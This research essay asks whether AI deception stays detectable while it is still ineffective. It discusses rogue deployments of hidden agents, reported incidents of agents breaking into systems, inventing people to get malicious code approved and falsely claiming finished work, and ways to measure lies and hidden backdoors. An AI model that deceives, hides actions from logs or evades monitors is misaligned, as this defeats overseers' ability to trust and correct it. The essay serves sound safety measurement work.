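In February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From this evidence, it judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

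Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. They thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.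 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because of the models' limited ability, the judgement could go out of date as soon as a better model arrives. A safeguard that works against strong deceivers would still be useful then. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. METR's conclusion is consistent with the window still being open in the summer of 2026, but it is not evidence that the window will stay open.

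### The forecast of 2020

The critic who argued with Hubinger in 2020 listed the kinds of warning shot to expect, with probabilities. These were conditional on progress being gradual and on AIs capable of deliberately causing the damage in question doing a significant amount of work before anyone had solved the problem in practice. The critic added these conditions because a warning might also fail to appear if people solved the problem first.

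| Severity of the warning | Probability | Example from 2020 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly lost trust | 95% | An assistant pretends that it can't use a scheduling website | Yes |
| Comparable to something the law punishes | 90% | An AI running a company embezzles money | Yes, during tests on the real internet |
| A lot of damage and huge news | 60% | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides its plans from everyone | Probably not |
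| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% | None given | No known case |

The mildest tier of AI deception has clearly occurred. Replit's agent caused real trouble for a customer and embarrassed the company, and coding agents often falsely claim to have finished work.

If tests count, the second tier has occurred. Breaking into a company's database is a crime in most countries when a person does it, and inventing people to get malicious code approved is at least as deceptive as the critic's examples. Both happened in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, but the victims were real and nobody had authorised the models to attack them.

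The closest candidate for the third tier is an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as severe partly through luck. The incident was big news, but it did far less harm than the critic's examples, which included torture as well as the destroyed building.

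The 20% forecast remains largely untested. If METR is right that agents in early 2026 could not hide a large rogue deployment, they were probably far from able to take over the world, so the forecast's condition had not been met. The lack of a failed takeover is therefore very weak evidence about whether a failed attempt will come before a successful one.

The record favours the critic over anyone who expected few warnings of any kind. A sceptic who had given the second tier a 30% chance would have been three times as surprised by its arrival as the critic was. But Hubinger's prediction was about deceptively aligned systems, which behave well only to protect a hidden aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it assessed. The incidents therefore show that AIs can do alarming things before they are very capable, but not that a system with a hidden aim would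 reveal that aim.

### The cases nobody caught

A list of caught cases leaves out the attempts nobody noticed, so it can look the same whether the window is open or closing. In this invented example, people catch the same number of deceptions in each generation under two different assumptions.

| Generation | Caught | Missed if people always catch 80% | Missed if the share they catch falls from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20% |
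|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 30 | 80 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 240 |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | 640 |

In the last column, total attempts rise from 100 to 800 over four generations. This is plausible even if models don't become more inclined to deceive, because people are giving agents far more work. A developer who saw only the caught cases could not tell whether it was missing 40 deceptions or 640.

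The number of caught cases also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

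The larger search is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test it well. A search with a 50% chance of spotting each incident would find all four about one time in 16. The larger search also looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an agent that lied about ordinary work on an isolated computer.

How people discover a case can be more informative than the number of cases. AISI learned of the attempt on the open-source project from unusual network traffic, and Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and found that his data was recoverable. Neither discovery came from a system designed to catch that kind of deception. If most discoveries depend on luck, many similar attempts have probably gone unnoticed. Estimating how many requires planted cases or independent searches.

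### Do people act on warnings?

Detecting deception is useful only if people respond to it, and the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that they will. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, which he wrote in 2024, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same incident shows a dangerous tendency or a minor bug that the developer can easily patch. By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, and a failed attempt by a weak system will look amateurish or even endearing. Branwen's example is Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose threats against users in 2023 soon became a joke.

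Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that people have met AIs' lies and attempted escapes in laboratories with "a collective shrug", and that slightly more competent attempts will then seem like old news. They add that people might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI, for example that companies should hurry to build smarter AIs for defence. They point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

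They also doubt that AI developers understand their systems well enough to learn from failures. In their view, developers retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft.

Anthropic's first response to the break-ins fits Branwen's description well. In a letter to Congress, the company said the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this explanation. The change is also the best recent evidence against Branwen's pessimism, because a closer look at the transcripts led to a finding about the models in what had seemed to be an operational failure.

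Anthropic then added tests for the behaviour to its pre-release checks, installed monitors that can block an action as it happens, and set security requirements for outside testers. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. AISI stopped giving models open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Both organisations made these changes without a catastrophe, which supports the critic's 2020 view that smaller incidents can make institutions more careful.

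People can also avoid the circularity that Branwen describes by deciding in advance what will count as a warning. The 2020 forecast did this fairly well. It described each tier before any of the 2026 incidents, so anyone who now dismisses a break-in as trivial is disagreeing with a standard set six years earlier. A developer could go further and attach a response to each tier, such as a delay or an outside investigation.

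A harder objection is that these responses mostly make particular failures less likely without changing the overall direction. Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic until August 2026, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to another critic by listing costly steps the company had taken, including strict biological safeguards and support for state AI laws. But few of those steps were responses to a model's deception, so they don't show that catching deception slows a company down.

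Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. It did find that more alignment training reduced the behaviour on a test it had not trained for, and that its newest models showed the least of it. These results go beyond patching one scenario but fall well short of NASA's diagnosis.

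## How to measure detectability and effectiveness over time

To find out whether the window is open, a researcher could plot detectability and effectiveness for several generations of models and look for a stretch where detectability is high and effectiveness is low. Both are measured as shares of deceptive attempts, so the researcher has to know which of a model's false statements were attempts to deceive and which were mistakes.

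### Telling a lie from an error

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates lying from being mistaken by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure to misstate it. Most of its 1,500 examples use a claim that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts ask about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no claims, two related questions check whether the model's other answers are consistent with what it said. The model counts as believing something only if its neutral answers agree.

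Another model then records what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. If the answer under pressure contradicts the tested model's belief, that model has lied. A model that believes the poverty rate was 4% and says so under pressure is wrong but honest. Refusals and vague answers don't count as lies.

The researchers tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the best-known models, lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60).

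The second correlation probably exaggerates how much honesty declines with scale. Small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, so MASK can't record a lie. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13% of examples, but its beliefs were accurate in only 23%. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a consistent belief, the correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any run. Their forum post, *The MASK Benchmark*, makes the more cautious claim that honesty does not correlate with general capability.

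Some newer models lie much less. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 private examples, gives honesty scores of 79% for Claude 3 Opus, 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on. But the pressure prompts were tried out on seven older models, including an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may work better on those models than on later ones. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a test of seven newer models. Most still fit the old trend, but two were far more honest than it predicts.

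MASK measures how often models lie under pressure. The lies have no audience, so the test can't show whether anyone would notice or believe them. It also ignores statements that are true but misleading. But it does give researchers labelled lies and honest errors to show to observers. The labels are imperfect, since the automatic labels matched hand labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

Hollinsworth and colleagues list two other ways to establish what a model believes. The transcript may already contain the evidence, as when a tool reports a failed test and the agent then says it passed. Or researchers may have trained the belief into the model. Transcript evidence is the most useful for a long series of measurements, because it still works after a developer has withdrawn the model and nobody can question it.

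### Hits and false alarms

An observer who calls every statement a lie detects 100% of lies. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of honest statements that the observer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. If the levels of suspicion raised by lies and by honest statements each follow a bell curve, d′ is the distance between the two peaks.

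A detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of true statements has a d′ of about 1.7. One that catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 50% of true statements has a d′ of about 0.25. The second catches three quarters as many lies as the first, but it barely distinguishes lies from the truth because it flags true statements almost as often.

We can use d′ to compare some of the earlier experiments. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges recognised GPT-4 as a machine 46% of the time and mistook real people for machines 33% of the time, so d′ was about 0.3. Russell and colleagues' experts caught 92.7% of AI-written articles with about 3% false alarms, so d′ was about 3.3. The tasks were different, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the experts' suspicion alone.

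Observers can catch more lies by flagging more statements, but they also raise more false alarms and don't get any better at telling lies from honest statements. If the detector with a d′ of 1.7 became strict enough to flag only 1% of honest statements, it would catch about 26% of lies instead of 80%. Two points in a series are comparable only if the observers were equally strict, or if the researcher has corrected for the difference.

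### When lies are rare

Strictness matters a great deal in real use because most transcripts are honest. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive and the 80%/20% detector reads 100,000 of them. It flags 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 19,980 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 0.4% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same 80% hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

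A high summary score can hide a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed a Gemini agent's transcripts to a small open model and used an activation probe on that model to look for falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

Those false-alarm rates are per neutral turn, and a long transcript has many turns. If each turn in a 50-turn honest transcript had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 39% of such transcripts would have at least one. A series should therefore report the hit rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, with both rates measured per turn or both per transcript.

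Probes can also do much worse on material unlike their training examples. The five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scored between 0.57 and 0.72 on unfamiliar data, and caught 2% to 8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on a much more varied set of 163,016 transcripts. Their best probes scored 0.987 on agents with a hidden side task, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Their probes also worked better on larger models, which is some reason to hope that probes can keep up as models grow.

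### Estimating the lies nobody found

All these rates come from tests in which researchers know which statements are lies. In real use they don't, but they can estimate the number of missed lies by comparing two independent searches. Suppose that one method finds 40 lies, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first method found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the lies, there must be

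40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the two methods found 58 different lies, so they missed 42.

Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. False alarms make the estimate too high. If 10 of the second method's 30 finds were honest mistakes that the first method had not flagged, the correct estimate would be 40 × 20 / 12, or about 67.

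Skilled deception has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that lies found by one method are no easier for the other to find than the rest. In practice, both methods tend to find the clumsy lies and miss the skilled ones, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose each method independently catches 80% of clumsy lies and 10% of skilled ones. This table gives the average results for two generations that each tell 100 lies.

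| | 50 clumsy, 50 skilled | 20 clumsy, 80 skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each method | 45 | 24 |
| Found by both | 32.5 | 13.6 |
| Estimated total | 62 | 42 |
| Estimated number missed | 5 | 8 |
| Actual number missed | 42.5 | 65.6 |

The estimated total falls by a third, even though the second generation lies just as often. A developer could mistake the drop for progress on honesty when its models had only become better at lying.

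*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions are missing from incomplete logs. In the main test, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). In a simulation where the chance of losing a record depended on the action, the range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, and nothing in the output showed that it was wrong. An agent that hid its worst actions would create the same problem, because those actions would be more likely to be missing from the logs.

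Two detectors can also miss the same deception. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes audits by separate copies of Fable 5. The researchers worried that both copies would overlook the same understatements, so they repeated two of the main analyses with a model from another developer. A log search and a probe would probably be more independent than two language models reading the same text.

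Planting known cases avoids the assumption of independence and can show how much a search misses. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI auditors missed 57 of 110 defective pieces of code in all twenty readings. A longer search might still find some of these, since a defect with a 5% chance of being found per reading would be missed in all twenty 36% of the time. However, planted lies show how well a search detects real lies only if both are about equally well hidden.

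### Keeping a series comparable

The lie rates xAI has published for its Grok models show how easily a series breaks. The figures in the table come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and, after the company changed its name, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | MASK |
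| Grok 4.20 | 27% | a modified version of MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

MASK-Rectified no longer counts a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible response to objections like the one Smith and colleagues raised about the secret agent, but it means readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from greater honesty. The rate went up in the two comparisons that clearly use the same test, from Grok 4 to 4.1 and from Grok 4.5 to 4.6. xAI could have linked the two sets of results by scoring one older model on both versions of the test.

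The most important rule for keeping results comparable over time is to retest the same few anchor models in every round, both as deceivers and as detectors. Since the anchors stay the same, a change in their results means the test has changed. Anchors should be models whose weights the researchers can store, since a company can update or withdraw a model it hosts.

The tasks also have to stay the same, or at least overlap, from one round to the next. Researchers should keep some of them private, because a model may learn published tasks in training or recognise them as a test, as Fable 5.2 did with Vending-Bench.

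As in the Turing tests, researchers should also put the same effort into finding the prompt that elicits the most effective deception from each generation of models. They should record these instructed lies separately from lies that models tell without being instructed to.

No single observer can represent everyone, so researchers should give the same set of lies to a lay person, an expert, another AI model and an activation probe, and record the tools each had. They should recruit new human observers for each round, with experience similar to that of earlier panels, because people who take part every year will learn the task.

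Finally, evaluators should test each generation of models against both the old detectors kept as anchors and the best detectors available at the time. Results against the anchors show how much skill at deception has changed. Whether the window is open depends on the results against current detectors, because people would actually use those.

### Ratings plotted against general ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) come closest to the kind of chart described here. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as deceiver and as overseer. They plotted both ratings against general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected each rating to stay flat until a model was able enough to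 play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when further ability no longer helped.

In their version of Mafia, five villagers faced one mafioso. Both ratings rose with general ability, but the villagers' rating rose faster. If the two sides started with even chances and each new generation of models added 100 points to the villager rating and 50 to the mafioso rating, then after four generations a mafioso would win 24% of games against villagers of its own generation. This trend would keep the window open, and it is the opposite of the trend in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* ratings.

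The number of players may explain some of the difference. In the Mafia games, one model played all five villagers, so a better model improved five players on one side and only one on the other. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, whereas reasoning models had the highest deception ratings in *Among Us*.

In another game, models tried to hide a backdoor in a program, meaning code that misbehaves on one particular input. More capable models succeeded more often, and their ratings rose faster than those of the models checking the code. This was because they wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot. A chart of wins alone could not have shown that effectiveness rose while detectability stayed about the same.

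The study also estimates how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one through the best available chain of intermediate overseers. For a deceiver 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimate is 13.5% for Mafia and 10% for backdoors. These figures are extrapolations, because only 274 points separated the weakest model from the strongest.

Plotting such a chart against release dates shows how much time people have, while plotting it against general ability shows whether deception is growing faster or slower than ability overall. Epoch AI's index, a newer alternative to Arena scores for measuring general ability, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146, Gemini 3 Flash at 151 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155. The error range for Gemini 3 Flash overlaps both of the others, so the index can't reliably order models that are this close.

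Elo ratings are also limited because they describe only differences between players. If every deceiver and every overseer gained 100 points, the predicted results would be the same. Engels and colleagues note that companies may have updated some models during the two months of experiments, and that the team lost access to one model before the debate games. Both problems would be worse in a series that ran for years.

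### An invented example

This table uses invented numbers for five generations of a coding agent that sometimes claims to have finished work it skipped. The two observers are a user who reads only the final report and an auditor who also has the log and the best tools of the time. Both flag only 1% of honest reports. Each pair of figures gives the share of attempts to deceive that the observer detects, then the share that succeed against that observer.

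| Generation | Attempts per 1,000 tasks | User: detected / succeeded | Auditor: detected / succeeded | Detected by an auditor with generation 1 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60% / 20% | 98% / 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 50 | 45% / 40% | 95% / 3% | 85% |
| 3 | 30 | 25% / 65% | 90% / 7% | 60% |
| 4 | 20 | 12% / 80% | 80% / 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 5 | 5% / 90% | 60% / 35% | 15% |

Suppose the window counts as open when an observer detects more than half of the attempts and fewer than a quarter succeed. It then closes for the user after the first generation but stays open for the auditor through the fourth. In the fifth, the auditor still detects most attempts, but some of them too late, and 35% succeed. With the original tools, the auditor would have detected only about a third of attempts in the fourth generation, so better tools kept the window open longer.

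A chart of caught lies would look very different. The auditor catches 48 lies per 1,000 tasks in the second generation and only three in the fifth, mostly because the model attempts fewer. To observe 100 unprompted attempts in the fifth generation, researchers would need about 20,000 tasks, and even then the 60% detection rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Who could fill in the table

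Smyth and colleagues' file-review study would be the easiest place to start. Its logs show which claims of a complete review were false, and its planted defects show what a user who believed such a claim would miss. Researchers could give older and newer models the same files to review, then show the final reports to users and the logs to auditors. To measure effectiveness, they could record whether users accepted the work without further checks. They could also use activation probes on open models.

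Other data could fill only parts of the table. Scale Labs has tested many models on the same MASK questions, giving a fairly consistent record of their propensity to lie. Turing tests and experiments on AI-written text provide several years of detection rates for lay people, but the deception concerned only whether the writer was a human or an AI. Repeated hidden-role tournaments with fixed opponents could measure both detectability and effectiveness for AI observers.

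No developer or public body appears to publish measurements of both detectability and effectiveness for successive generations of models. Developers' system cards mostly report how often a model deceives in a test, and the tests change. AISI's public testing software includes a version of MASK, so other researchers can rerun it, but they would still measure only how often a model lies.

A developer can also publish a limit and then disregard it. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK and a week later announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. This is a weak reason, because false reports from coding agents are one of the most common kinds of AI deception that people have caught.
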